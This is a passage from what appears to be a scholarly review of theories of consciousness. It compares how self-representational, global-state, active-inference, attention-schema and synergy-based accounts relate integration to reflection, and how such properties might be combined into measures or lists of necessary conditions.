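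Kriegel thinks the two parts of a conscious state form a complex rather than a mere sum, which distinguishes it from Rosenthal's two separate states. (This "complex" is unrelated to IIT's.) A sum exists whenever its parts exist, but a complex exists only while its parts are connected in a particular way. A molecule, for example, stops existing if its atoms drift apart, even though the atoms survive. On his view, one part of the conscious state represents the light, another represents the first part, and a psychological process joins them, much as the brain binds the colour of a passing car to its sound. The theory therefore requires integration in the sense of binding, but not a high Φ or global broadcast.

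The philosopher Charles Siewert imagined someone with blindsight who can prompt herself to judge what is in her blind field, and can then form judgements about those judgements. Kriegel thinks such a person could have an unconscious perception and a second-order judgement about it, but still have no visual experience because nothing has joined the two. Rosenthal could answer that she reached the second-order judgement by conscious inference, which his theory already excludes. A better test would use Kriegel's further claim that the joined state should have effects that its parts lack when they merely occur together. Researchers would need to find people in whom both parts were active but separate.

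Kriegel also uses this claim to criticise Rosenthal. On Rosenthal's theory, a perception becomes conscious only because another state, a higher-order thought, represents it, so the perception itself does not change. Kriegel infers that being conscious cannot give the perception any new effects. Rosenthal accepts part of this, and has written that people easily overestimate how much a state's being conscious contributes to planning and reasoning. But the higher-order thought can still have its own effects, so the theory does not make awareness useless.

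The binding is also meant to rule out empty higher-order thoughts. Without a first-order state, one of the two parts is missing, so there is no complex and no conscious state.

Levine doubts that binding can join a representation of a tomato to a representation of that representation. When the visual system binds colour to shape, a single representation, "this is red and square", replaces "this is red" and "that is square". It is hard to see what the equivalent would be in the tomato case. If the contents of the two representations merge, the state no longer has two parts. This is a problem for Kriegel, who wants a natural, causal account of representation, because one part of a state can cause another but a state cannot cause itself. If the contents do not merge, the two representations are still two states, even if the neurons behind them fire in synchrony.

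Kriegel could say that binding is only an analogy and that some other process joins the parts. But until someone describes that process, the theory doesn't explain how integration and reflection are connected.

### When a state misrepresents itself

Josh Weisberg raised a different objection in 2008, that the complex guarantees a first-order part but not that the awareness describes it correctly. Suppose a driver's visual system represents the light as red while the self-representing part represents the driver as seeing green. According to Levine, Kriegel accepts in his later book that the driver would experience green. The first-order part then has no influence on how the experience feels, which was also the problem with empty thoughts.

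Levine takes this a step further and imagines removing the idle first-order part altogether. Kriegel has to say that the driver's experience then disappears, because the complex no longer exists. But if the awareness alone fixed how the experience felt, it is unclear why removing the first-order part would make any difference to the driver. Kriegel can insist that it would, but his theory doesn't explain why.

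Kidd (2009), in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, tries to rule out misrepresentation by using indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" that refer to whoever is speaking and to the place and time at which they speak. A person who says "I am here now" therefore cannot be wrong. Kidd suggests that the self-representing part works in a similar way. It refers to whatever qualities belong to the state it is joined to, without using a description such as "seeing green" that might fail to match them. If that state represents red, the driver is aware of seeing red.

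Kidd claims only that such errors do not happen in a world like ours, not that they are logically impossible, because Kidd wants self-representation to be an ordinary natural phenomenon and naturalistic theories treat representation as a relation that can fail. People can still be wrong when they introspect, for example by thinking they are angry when they are jealous, because introspection involves a separate representation. Kidd would presumably have to explain Rosenthal's evidence from change blindness the same way.

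This answers Weisberg's objection, but it gives reflection a much smaller role. The first-order part now determines everything about how the experience feels, and the awareness only picks the experience out, as the word "this" would. Computer programs routinely use pointers to their own data, and few people think that these make a program aware of anything. Kidd would say that such pointers do not represent in the right sense, but acknowledges that nobody has yet explained in natural terms how the right sort of representation arises.

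Kidd's proposal also makes reflection depend on integration. Outside a complex, the self-representing part has nothing to refer to and so contributes no content to experience. In Kriegel's version, the two parts can exist separately and keep their contents.

### Van Gulick's global states

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick proposed in 2004 that a mental state becomes conscious when it joins a "higher-order global state". In a later passage that Kidd quotes, he describes this as recruiting the state into a globally integrated complex. On this view, self-awareness comes from the organisation of the whole complex, which includes the recruited state as a component, and no separate thought is needed to represent that state. In 2022 Van Gulick linked the idea to workspace theory, arguing that the integrated states that form in a global workspace all involve implicit self-awareness.

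This self-awareness is implicit in that the driver need not think "I am seeing a red light". It is roughly like the way a cyclist leaning into a bend adjusts for speed and balance without thinking about either. A mind can use a perception as its own, by relating it to its memories, revising it, or attending to it, without separately representing that it has the perception. On this view, a workspace theorist does not have to add self-monitoring to broadcast, because broadcast already brings some self-awareness.

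Weisberg's counterexample is a person who is jealous without being aware of it. The jealousy affects the person's moods, judgements, speech and heartbeat, which in turn affect the jealousy. It seems to be widely integrated and implicitly self-aware in Van Gulick's sense, yet unconscious. One might reply that the person feels the jealousy but does not recognise it as jealousy. Kidd thinks this reply does not work for subliminal pictures and sounds, but those are poor examples of wide integration, because an unseen stimulus usually does not ignite the workspace.

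A better reply is that a state can have many effects without being available. Jealousy might affect a person's mood and speech by separate routes without entering the workspace as something they can reason about. If it did enter, they could use it to explain their own rudeness. This reply answers the counterexample, but being able to use the fact that one is jealous looks like explicit self-knowledge, and the more of that Van Gulick requires, the closer his theory comes to Rosenthal's.

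Kidd raises a related dilemma. If integration alone makes a state conscious, self-awareness no longer explains anything. If self-awareness explains why the state is conscious, Van Gulick has to specify which kind, because some kinds are unconscious. Van Gulick could reply that the self-awareness is itself a certain way of being integrated, so there is no need to choose. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that a base language model has a workspace without self-monitoring. This could count against Van Gulick's theory only if researchers had a way to detect implicit self-awareness other than finding a workspace.

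### A world model that contains itself

*A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025) builds its theory on active inference, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain either revises its beliefs or acts to change the input. A "belief" here is a set of probabilities and need not be anything the person would put into words. The brain also estimates each signal's precision, meaning how reliable it is, and gives precise signals more weight.

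In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) read the theory's three conditions as jointly necessary. For each one, the table adds a finding that would count against it.

| Condition | What the system must do | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **A world model**, or "epistemic field" | Simulate a single world that determines what it can know and act on | Experience in someone whose brain had no unified model of their situation |
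| **Inferential competition** | Admit only those interpretations that fit together and reduce uncertainty over the long term | A person who reliably experienced the interpretation that lost |
| **Epistemic depth** | Circulate the resulting beliefs through the whole system, so that the model contains knowledge of itself | Vivid experience after this circulation had broken down |

The world model covers the body, memories and sense of self as well as the surroundings. Minimal phenomenal experience, in which meditators report almost no content, might seem to be a counterexample. Laukkonen and colleagues could answer that the world model remains even when it is nearly empty. They would then have to explain how a nearly empty world model differs from no world model, preferably in a way researchers could measure.

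Competition resembles the selection of contents in workspace theory, but the winner also has to fit the rest of the model. Laukkonen and colleagues call this Bayesian binding. Suppose a driver at dusk sees a blurred red spot, which could be a brake light or a traffic light. The table gives invented numbers for how well each interpretation fits the spot and how well it fits the rest of the driver's model, which includes a junction ahead and no car in front.

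| | Fits the spot | Fits the rest of the model | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake light** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% |
| **Traffic light** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% |

The brake light interpretation would win if there were only the spot to explain, but the driver sees a traffic light because that makes better sense of the whole scene. This example is simplified, since the theory concerns uncertainty over the long term and not just at one moment, but it shows why competition could produce unity. Interpretations that do not fit together cannot all win, so a single coherent scene remains. However, coherence is not quite the same as unity, since two drivers on the same road may have compatible views of it without sharing an experience. The theory therefore needs the single world model as well as the competition to explain why the winning interpretations belong to one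 experience.

Epistemic depth is the reflective condition. The finished world model returns as input to the processes that built it, so the model comes to include itself. In the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen presents this as the source of the sense of "knowing that you know". Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish epistemic depth from self-consciousness because the knowledge is spread through the whole model and is not about a particular person.

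A loop alone would not produce such knowledge. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, the output returns as input and causes a howl, but the howl doesn't represent the sound system. Laukkonen and colleagues add a "hyper-model" that encodes and controls how much weight each layer of inference receives. The hyper-model is a much better candidate for reflection because it carries information about how the system is working. *Awareness of being* also suggests that attention to one's own current mode of thinking might be one basis for epistemic depth, though it labels this idea speculative.

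The hyper-model affects whether integration alone would produce reflection in this theory. It would if recurrent sharing were enough for the model to contain knowledge of itself. But if the system also needs a hyper-model, a brain could in principle share its beliefs widely without having one, and reflection would be an additional requirement.

Laukkonen says that each condition can be falsified but that the loop is the hardest to test. As evidence for the loop, Laukkonen cites meditators who can make themselves briefly lose consciousness. While they are unconscious, activity in different brain regions becomes less coordinated. This fits the theory, but it also fits IIT and workspace theory, which predict that experience fails when brain regions stop working together. The finding does not show that the meditators lost a model of themselves in particular.

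Laukkonen adds that sharing breaks down in the same way under propofol and ketamine. The ketamine example may count against the theory, because Sarasso and colleagues studied volunteers who were unresponsive on ketamine but later described vivid dreams. If widespread sharing had broken down in such volunteers, they would have had experiences without it. The theory's defenders would do better to argue that ketamine leaves enough sharing in place, and to specify in advance how much is enough.

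Ma and Kanai address a different problem, how to tell whether a system meets the conditions. A researcher who models a brain or a machine as holding beliefs has partly chosen those beliefs. Ma and Kanai propose that any organisation relevant to consciousness must belong to the system regardless of an observer's labels, and must show up in how the system responds when someone interferes with it. They describe three systems that would fail. In the first, the world model exists only in an outside reader's interpretation. In the second, an external scheduler picks which beliefs win, so the beliefs do not really compete. The third replays a recording of the right activity, which continues unchanged when someone alters part of it. These examples would help researchers decide whether a particular system is a fair test case for the theory, but they do not test whether the theory is true. Ma and Kanai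 consider it an open question whether any existing implementation would meet their requirements.

### Models of attention and learned self-knowledge

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano tries to reconcile the theories by changing what they have to explain. In his attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, as it builds a model of the body to control movement. The model leaves out neurons and signals and represents attention as an inner awareness that takes hold of things, so people believe they have such an awareness.

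This is a form of illusionism, the view that experience is not what introspection makes it seem. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, argues that any working theory will need some element of illusionism because the brain's models are never fully accurate. He thinks adding an illusionist layer would greatly strengthen both IIT and workspace theory. With this layer added to workspace theory, broadcast would make a content available, and a model of that process would lead the person to describe it as an experience.

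In Graziano's reconciliation, reflection clearly adds something to integration, since a brain could broadcast contents without modelling that it does so. The addition explains why people think and say that they have experiences, and for a convinced illusionist, nothing more needs explaining. Anyone else can accept this explanation and still ask whether a brain with a workspace but no such model would have experiences. The reconciliation therefore supports the conjunctive view only for those willing to give up phenomenal consciousness as most of the other theorists understand it.

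The psychologist Axel Cleeremans argues that a brain becomes conscious by learning, without conscious effort, to represent its own activity and what that activity leads to. In his view, processing information about the world is not enough, and the brain must also acquire, over time, something like a theory of itself. For example, one network might learn to recognise objects while a second learns to judge, from the first one's activity, when its answers are likely to be right.

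Cleeremans sees this as a way to bring higher-order theory and workspace theory together. Reflection could then develop well after integration, as self-monitoring may have done in language models. It would count against the account if newborn babies had experiences before they had learned anything about their own states. That is difficult to establish, because learning begins before birth and babies cannot report their experiences. The account also needs an explanation of why learning matters. An exact copy of an adult's brain would have the same representations of itself without having learned them. It would be odd if the copy had no experiences, so what matters is probably having these representations, and learning is how brains happen to acquire them.

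### Added, produced or a special form

These theories all involve some integration and some reflection, but they relate them differently.

| | Integration | Reflection | How reflection is related to integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kriegel** | Binding of a perception to an awareness of it | Peripheral awareness of the perception | Added, then joined |
| **Van Gulick** | Global integration in a workspace | Implicit self-awareness | A special form of it |
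| **Laukkonen and colleagues** | Competition and recurrent sharing | A world model that contains itself | Produced by it, or added if the hyper-model is separate |
| **Graziano** | Broadcast of attended contents | A simplified model of attention | Added |
| **Cleeremans** | Processing that can feed a workspace | Learned representations of the brain's own activity | Added through learning |

A theory that adds reflection to integration gives experience two independent conditions, each of which can occur without the other. Kriegel's theory fits this description, because the brain can bind colour to shape without any awareness of a mental state, and the imaginary blindsight patient has a higher-order judgement without that binding.

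If integration produces reflection, a system with enough of the right integration will also have reflection unless something interferes. Reflection may still be necessary for consciousness, but in practice it is no longer a separate requirement. To show that reflection matters, a researcher would have to block it while leaving the integration intact.

The third possibility rules out such an experiment. If reflection is a special form of integration, as Van Gulick suggests, then nothing can have reflection without integration. The conjunctive view becomes the claim that experience needs one particular kind of integration, just as requiring a shape to be both a rectangle and a square is the same as requiring a square.

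Evidence about one kind of reflection will not settle the matter for the others. Typists appear to correct some errors they cannot report, which suggests that error monitoring does not depend on broadcast. Prefrontal damage can impair metacognition without a matching loss of perception. Both results favour treating these abilities as additions. But the theories of Kriegel, Van Gulick, and Laukkonen and colleagues concern an awareness that supposedly accompanies every experience, and neither experiment measured that. Nobody has yet found a way to remove or even detect this awareness separately from the experience it is supposed to explain.

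## Can both be combined in one measure?

Researchers could combine integration and reflection into a single score, calculate it for people in different states, and see whether it rises and falls with experience. This would not avoid the difficulty of separating the two, because researchers would have to choose a rule for combining them, and any choice assumes an answer to whether consciousness needs both.

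### What each rule assumes

Suppose that researchers have scored three systems from 0 to 1 on integration and on reflection. The table uses invented scores.

| | Integration | Reflection | Sum | Product | Minimum | At least 0.4 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly integrated** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | No |
| **Balanced** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| **Mostly reflective** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | No |

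If consciousness is the sum of integration and reflection, all three systems are equally conscious. A system with no reflection would still get a positive total from its integration, as would a system with no integration from its reflection. Anyone who takes a positive total to mean some experience has therefore assumed that each property is sufficient without the other.

The product and the minimum are both 0 whenever either score is 0, so they make both properties necessary, as the conjunctive view does. They also make the two jointly sufficient, which the conjunctive view leaves open. Only the product lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on the other. A system that scores 0.9 and 0.2 has a product of 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 of a system that scores 0.4 on both. Their minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, which reverses the order. A threshold allows no degrees. If it is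 0.4 for each property, a system that scores 0.4 on both passes, just like one that scores 0.9 on both, and a system that scores 0.39 on either fails.

People who build economic and social indexes face the same choice. *Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of training slides for the European Commission, compares three options rated for safety and taste. One scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste, another scores 1 and 10, and the last scores 5 on both. The balanced option comes last by ordinary average (5.5, 5.5 and 5.0) but first by geometric mean, the square root of the product (4.2, 3.2 and 5.0). Most people would refuse food that scored 1 for safety however good it tasted. They know this from experience with food, not from either formula, and nobody has comparable knowledge about integration and reflection.

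To choose the rule using evidence, researchers would need systems that score high on one property and low on the other, and independent evidence of whether those systems had experiences. People who are awake score high on both properties and people in deep sleep probably score low on both, so every rule ranks them the same way.

### Scales without a common unit

Integration and reflection also have no common unit, which is easy to miss when both are scored from 0 to 1. Φ has no upper limit, while the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which measures how well confidence tracks accuracy, is 1 for an ideal observer. No fact determines how large an increase in Φ equals an increase of 0.1 in this ratio. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends adding indicators when they share a unit, and warns that the weights in a sum determine how much of one indicator makes up for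 a lack of another.

This affects some rules more than others. Suppose a change of unit doubles every integration score in the table. The sums become 1.9, 1.5 and 1.1, and the mostly integrated system now comes first. The minimums become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the two lopsided systems no longer tie. The products all double, so their order stays the same. The threshold rule also gives the same results if the researcher doubles the integration threshold.

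Products and thresholds therefore work better without a common unit, but a product can make a property necessary only if that property's scale has a true zero. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), for example, stayed above 0.1 even in people under general anaesthesia, so low integration would never have brought a product that used the raw index down to 0. A threshold needs a justification for its value, such as 0.4.

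A common way to make scales comparable is to set the lowest value in a data set to 0 and the highest to 1. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness Using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (Ugail and Howard, 2025) does this for three properties of brain activity and then adds them with weights. The properties are the persistence of patterns over time, the coordination between slow and fast rhythms, and how much the brain's synchrony varies. In one simulation of nine brain states, the raw values for coordination ranged only from 0.027 to 0.032. Ordinary wakefulness had the lowest value and so scored 0, while deep sleep scored above 0.5. Wakefulness still had a higher total than deep sleep because of the other two properties. If the data set had excluded the psychedelic state, which had the highest coordination value, deep sleep would have scored 1 for coordination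 even though its raw value was the same.

### Information that only the whole carries

In *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge*, Krti Tallam proposes that consciousness is synergistic information that a system carries about itself. This is meant to be a single quantity that is both integrated and reflective, so that two separate scores don't have to be combined.

The proposal relies on partial information decomposition, a method that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. It divides up what several sources show about a target. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain the idea with letters. If two letters contain the same message, their information is redundant, because either one is enough. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic,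 because a reader needs both. Information is unique if only one of the letters provides it. For two sources, A and B, the parts add up as follows:

A alone = redundant + unique to A

B alone = redundant + unique to B

A and B together = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, connect redundancy with the economist Robert Aumann's concept of common knowledge, which is what two people both know and each know that the other knows. They define synergy as the difference between what can be learned about the target by combining what each source provides separately and what can be learned by observing both sources together. For example, if two coins are tossed and two people each see a different one, neither learns anything about whether the coins match. Combining what they learned separately about the match therefore gives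 no information, but someone who sees both coins knows the answer.

Tallam calls synergy "uncommon knowledge", and defines uncommon self-knowledge as synergy that a system's parts have about the system's own future:

Syn(parts now → whole system next) > 0

A system is then conscious to the extent that it has such information. This resembles Van Gulick's view that reflection is a special form of integration, but adds a formula. Tallam conjectures that having this information is identical to being conscious, and says that failed predictions would refute the conjecture.

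### Separating consciousness from metacognition

Tallam treats metacognition as redundant self-knowledge, meaning that several parts of a system can each report the same fact about the system, even when they are separated. Tallam treats consciousness as synergistic self-knowledge, which is lost when the parts are separated. On this view, a system could monitor itself perfectly and have no experience.

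The distinction does not fit all metacognition. Suppose a person has to say whether a light is on the left or the right and is equally likely to be wrong on either side. Neither the person's answer nor the light's position is enough on its own to show whether the answer was wrong, but the two together are. Detecting one's own error, a standard example of metacognition, therefore depends on synergistic information about oneself. Tallam could reply that the result counts as metacognition only after several parts of the brain have received it, but then the measure would have to exclude the comparison that produced the result.

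Tallam uses the distinction to make different predictions from the three main theories.

| Theory | What the theory implies | What Tallam predicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrated information theory** | A densely connected grid with a high Φ is highly conscious | The grid is close to unconscious if it has no self-model, while a system with a modest Φ may be highly conscious |
| **Global workspace theory** | A content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it | Experience goes with the integration that happens 50–100 milliseconds before broadcast, because broadcast makes information redundant |
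| **Higher-order theories** | Representing one's own state makes it conscious | Confidence follows redundant self-knowledge and experience follows synergistic self-knowledge, so losing synergy can impair experience and leave some metacognition |

The prediction about the grid has the usual problem that a grid cannot report anything. The one about timing is easier to test, since recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity can resolve such intervals. But if synergy leads to broadcast, both will be stronger on trials in which people say they saw something, so researchers would have to find trials with only one of them. They would then have to decide whether a person with synergy but no broadcast had an experience, even though that person might be unable to report anything.

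Tallam cites blindsight as evidence for the prediction about confidence, because visual experience disappears while metacognitive reports supposedly survive in part. But results from the best-studied patient, GY, suggest the opposite, because his confidence was a poor guide to which of his guesses were right.

Tallam also predicts that disturbing a language model's middle layers will impair the model's reports about itself more than its performance on other tasks. These layers reportedly carry more synergistic information than the early and late ones. The result may depend heavily on which other tasks are tested, because removing the most active J-space patterns from one of Anthropic's models ruined its multi-step reasoning but not its sentiment classification.

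### Two XOR units pass the test

The definition can be applied to the two-unit network whose φ was 1 bit, in which A and B both take the value A XOR B at the next step. Neither unit alone provides any information about the network's next state, but the two together provide 1 bit. If no part can be negative, the redundant and unique parts in the equations above must then be 0, so the whole bit is synergistic. The network therefore has uncommon self-knowledge by Tallam's definition, although it has no evident self-model.

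Tallam considers a single XOR gate and concludes that it lacks uncommon self-knowledge because its synergy concerns only its inputs. But if two such gates each receive their own output and the other's, as in the network above, their inputs are the system's own state.

Tallam also rules out Aaronson's expander graph because it has no self-model, but a self-model is not part of the definition. Suppose the smallest version of Aaronson's system with repeated values receives its own output as its next input. Both new numbers can then be the remainder after dividing the sum of the two old ones by *p*. Neither old number alone narrows down the result, so the synergy is log₂*p* bits, which grows without limit as *p* increases. The definition therefore has the same consequence that Aaronson found unacceptable in integrated information theory.

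The network also counts against one of Tallam's more speculative ideas, that experiences are hard to put into words because nobody can summarise synergistic information without losing it. Recording only whether A and B differ preserves all the information they carry about the next state, even though leaving out either unit loses the whole bit.

### Synergy as a measure of integration alone

*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) calculates the same kind of synergy for small networks but treats it only as a measure of integration. The table compares this synergy, in bits, with φ from integrated information theory 4.0, calculated from causes only and averaged over the network's states.

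| How two units update | Total information | φ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each keeps its own value** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **They swap values** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Both take A XOR B** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **One takes A XOR B, the other becomes 0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the units swap values, each depends entirely on the other, so φ is high. But there is no synergy, because information from the two units never comes together. Griffith argues that zero is the better result, since a brain whose identical hemispheres merely copied their states back and forth would not have a single experience. In the last network, information comes together in one unit, but φ is 0. A system can therefore have either synergy or φ without the other, because synergy requires information to converge, while φ requires parts to depend on one another irreducibly. Even if Tallam's measure captured reflection, it would not combine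 reflection with the kind of integration that matters in integrated information theory.

Tallam's quantity also seems not to capture reflection. Griffith's calculation does not involve self-knowledge, yet it gives the same answer as Tallam's definition for the XOR network. Tallam's quantity is reflective only in that its target is the system's own next state.

### Predicting a state and representing it

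To represent itself, a system must do much more than carry information about its next state. Today's weather carries information about tomorrow's, but it does not represent itself. The bit in the XOR network measures how well an observer who knew both units' states could predict their next states. Nothing in the network uses that prediction to guide anything else.

A representation can also be wrong. A driver can believe that the light looked green when it looked red, and higher-order theorists rely on such mistakes being possible when they discuss higher-order thoughts without a matching perception. The XOR network cannot be wrong about its next state in this way. If a fault gives one unit the wrong value, the units no longer follow their rule, but the network has not misrepresented itself.

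Tallam anticipates part of this problem. A sufficiently complex thermostat with feedback, for example, might predict its own behaviour without being a plausible candidate for consciousness. To exclude such cases, Tallam requires the information to be synergistic, which rules out systems whose parts only keep track of themselves, and to concern the system's integrated future, not just local variables. The XOR network meets both requirements, since its information is entirely synergistic and concerns the state of the whole. Tallam acknowledges that researchers would still have to determine by experiment where the boundary lies. But they have no independent evidence of experience in very simple systems with which to determine it.

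The obvious fix is to require a self-model as well, as Tallam already does in judging the expander graph. This would exclude the XOR network, but the measure would no longer capture both integration and reflection. Researchers would have one score for synergy and another for self-modelling, and would again need a rule for combining them.

Anaesthesia reduces synergy in the brain, but Tallam says such findings do not directly confirm the proposal, because they do not concern self-knowledge in the specific reflexive sense. That caution is right, but it implies that reflexive self-knowledge is more than the synergy in the definition.

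### Which measure of synergy?

Tallam's proposal relies on partial information decomposition, which for two sources gives only three equations for four unknown quantities. Researchers therefore need another definition to fix one of them. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. No measure can have all the properties researchers want, because some of them are mathematically incompatible.

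Tallam's main claim depends only on whether synergy is zero, and Tallam conjectures that the choice of measure will not usually affect this. But it can, as in a pair of units that each keep their own value. Each unit alone provides 1 bit about the pair's next state, and the two together provide 2, so by the equations the synergy equals the redundancy. Williams and Beer's original measure gives a redundancy of 1 bit, because each unit provides the same amount of information. Critics objected that the two units provide the same amount of information about different things, and many later measures give a redundancy of 0.

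The choice of measure therefore determines whether two units that have no influence on each other count as slightly conscious. Most researchers would choose a measure that gives 0, although Liardi and colleagues report that some still defend a positive amount of redundancy in such cases. But for the XOR network, every measure without negative parts gives 1 bit of synergy, so switching between these measures would not remove that false positive.

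Rival measures also give different results for less artificial quantities. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes an example with two sources in which four measures yield no unique information and three others yield some, one of them only by making the redundancy negative.

Dividing a system into three or more parts causes a deeper problem. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives a proof using two coin tosses and a third value that records whether they differ. Any two of these values determine the third, so all three together carry only 2 bits. Yet if independent sources share no redundant information, the separate pieces of information add up to more than 2 bits. Tallam takes this kind of result as a reason to ask only whether synergy is present. But applying the definition to a brain still requires deciding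 what its parts are, and the synergy between two regions may look different when they are divided into smaller areas.

### Other measures with several parts

In *Tractatus de Conscientia*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) require a system to have both "internal unity" and "available unity" greater than 0. Internal unity is how much better the whole predicts its next state than the parts do separately. Available unity is how much more the whole influences reports or actions than the separate parts do. They calculate internal unity for every acceptable way of dividing the system and keep the lowest result.

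This is a threshold rule, so it doesn't need to specify how much of one quantity makes up for a lack of the other. But available unity is closer to broadcast than to reflection. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a separate "self-index", an internal code that predicts the system's updates and reports across different situations, but leave it out of the rule. To calculate available unity, they take the information the whole gives about a later report or action and subtract the information each part gives about it. For two parts, by the equations above, the result equals synergy minus redundancy. Sending the same content to speech by a second, backup route could therefore lower a brain's available unity.

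Another theory, presented in *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds* (Gillon, 2025), includes reflection as a component. It holds that the brain builds an integrated state and then evaluates it for qualities such as coherence and emotional importance. The brain records the results as a list of numbers, or vector, attached to the state. If all the numbers are 0, there is no experience, so under this theory integration alone is not sufficient. A larger vector goes with a more intense experience.

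However, measuring the size of a vector brings back the problem of compensation. If size means ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares, evaluations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.91, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.71. The lopsided state would be the more intense experience, although the product and the minimum both rank it lower. Gillon predicts better memory under stress, when the vector should be larger, but many theories of emotion and memory would predict that too.

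Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, suggests that minds arise when recursive computation passes some threshold of integration and a system represents itself as a unified agent. Fitz plans to look for self-models in networks of communicating programs. Like the proposals by Tallam, Gillon, and Sienicki and Sienicki, this one describes what researchers might look for but includes no measurements from brains.

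Researchers have applied some other measures to data, but these do not measure reflection. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) calculated integrated information for the models with which simulated agents predict their observations and choose actions. Integrated information correlated with the agents' free energy, which is roughly how badly a model accounts for what the agent observes, and the correlation was stronger for larger models. The models include the agents' own internal states, but the calculation measures how integrated a model is, not whether it represents the agent as perceiving anything.

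Ugail and Howard tested their weighted sum in simulations and on one night's recording from a healthy adult. They used 15 short segments each of wakefulness, moderately deep sleep and REM sleep. The sum was highest in wakefulness, lowest in moderately deep sleep and intermediate in REM sleep. One sleeper is too few to show that the pattern is general. The sum also has no term for reflection, so the result could not show whether reflection matters. Adding such a term would not be enough, because the researchers choose the weights that best separate states they already regard as more or less conscious. If reflection and integration both fell during sleep, a weight of 0 for reflection might separate the states almost as well as a large one.

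## Should several necessary conditions replace a single measure?

Tallam's measure gave a positive score to a network of two XOR units, and the obvious fix was to require a self-model as well. If conditions have to be added to a measure by hand, it might be better to replace the measure with a list of conditions. A system would then have to meet every condition, and doing well on one would not make up for failing another.

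### Three reasons to look for both

Researchers who look for both integration and reflection may have any of three reasons, which are easy to confuse.

Consciousness may need several things at once, as a fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen. On this conjunctive view, more of one cannot make up for a lack of another.

A researcher may instead think several tests give better evidence than one. A doctor who suspects a broken wrist presses on the bone and orders an X-ray, but treats pain and a line on the image as evidence of a fracture, not as what a fracture consists of.

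Or the researcher who doesn't know which theory is right may want to give each some weight. If a friend is coming by train or bus, it makes sense to check both timetables, although the friend will use only one.

Someone might look for both integration and reflection because they are unsure which one is enough for consciousness, or because they think consciousness requires both. Either way, a system with both properties looks like the best candidate, but the two reasons lead to different conclusions about a system with only one. Suppose someone is 50% confident that integration alone is enough for consciousness and 50% confident that reflection alone is. If they learn that a system has integration but no reflection, they should be 50% confident that it is conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness requires both should conclude that the system is not conscious.

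### The case for several conditions

Integration alone and reflection alone each admit systems that few people would call conscious. Tononi's grid has a high Φ, and a unit that copies a light sensor's state has a simple higher-order representation. Requiring both conditions excludes both systems, because the grid has no reflection and the sensor and unit together have a φ of 0.

Single theories also often list several conditions. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, divide workspace theory into four: specialised processes that work in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, global broadcast, and attention that lets the workspace draw on one process after another. According to the theory, each is necessary and the four together are sufficient. Someone who accepts this list cannot object to the conjunctive view merely because it has more than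 one condition.

Different features of experience may also need different explanations, as in the argument from unity and subjectivity. Metzinger's account of suffering shows how this could work. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* explains, he thinks a system can suffer only if it has experiences, it has a self-model that makes a bad state feel like its own, some of its states feel bad, and it cannot recognise those states as mere representations. Each of these four conditions explains something different about suffering. Metzinger concludes that engineers could prevent artificial suffering by reliably leaving out any one of them.

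A list of conditions for consciousness would be as convincing as a single measure if each condition explained something the others did not. Metzinger's list does not support the view that consciousness requires several conditions together, because it makes a self-model necessary for suffering but not for experience.

Metzinger has also tried to find conditions for conscious representation in general by combining constraints from experience, theories of representation and neurobiology. In *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness*, Wiese (2018) thought this approach could eventually give necessary and sufficient conditions. But more than a decade after Metzinger proposed it, Wiese still saw obstacles and no mature science of consciousness.

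### Three problems with a list

A list of necessary conditions is easy to tailor to our intuitions. If a grid seems unconscious, we can add reflection. If a grid with a monitoring circuit still seems unconscious, we can add concepts, then a body, then goals. The final list will match our judgements about these systems because we used those judgements to write it, so it is little help in deciding whether a disputed system is conscious. To justify a condition, its defenders need evidence from humans or an explanation of what it contributes to experience.

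Evidence from humans is limited because it is hard to tell which features of human consciousness are essential and which just happen to occur in humans. *From cacophony to hierarchy* discusses this difficulty, which Henry Shevlin calls the specificity problem. A list of conditions that describes humans in enough detail will exclude everything else, while a vague one will include very simple systems.

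The list may also be insufficient for consciousness. In Griffith's network of two units that swap values at every step, φ is 2 bits. Each unit also holds a copy of the other's previous state, so if a copy is enough for representation, the network represents its own state. It therefore meets undemanding versions of both conditions. Defenders of the conjunctive view can require a richer kind of reflection, such as a thought with concepts. But that requirement would exclude most simple systems by itself, so they would need a separate reason to keep Φ.

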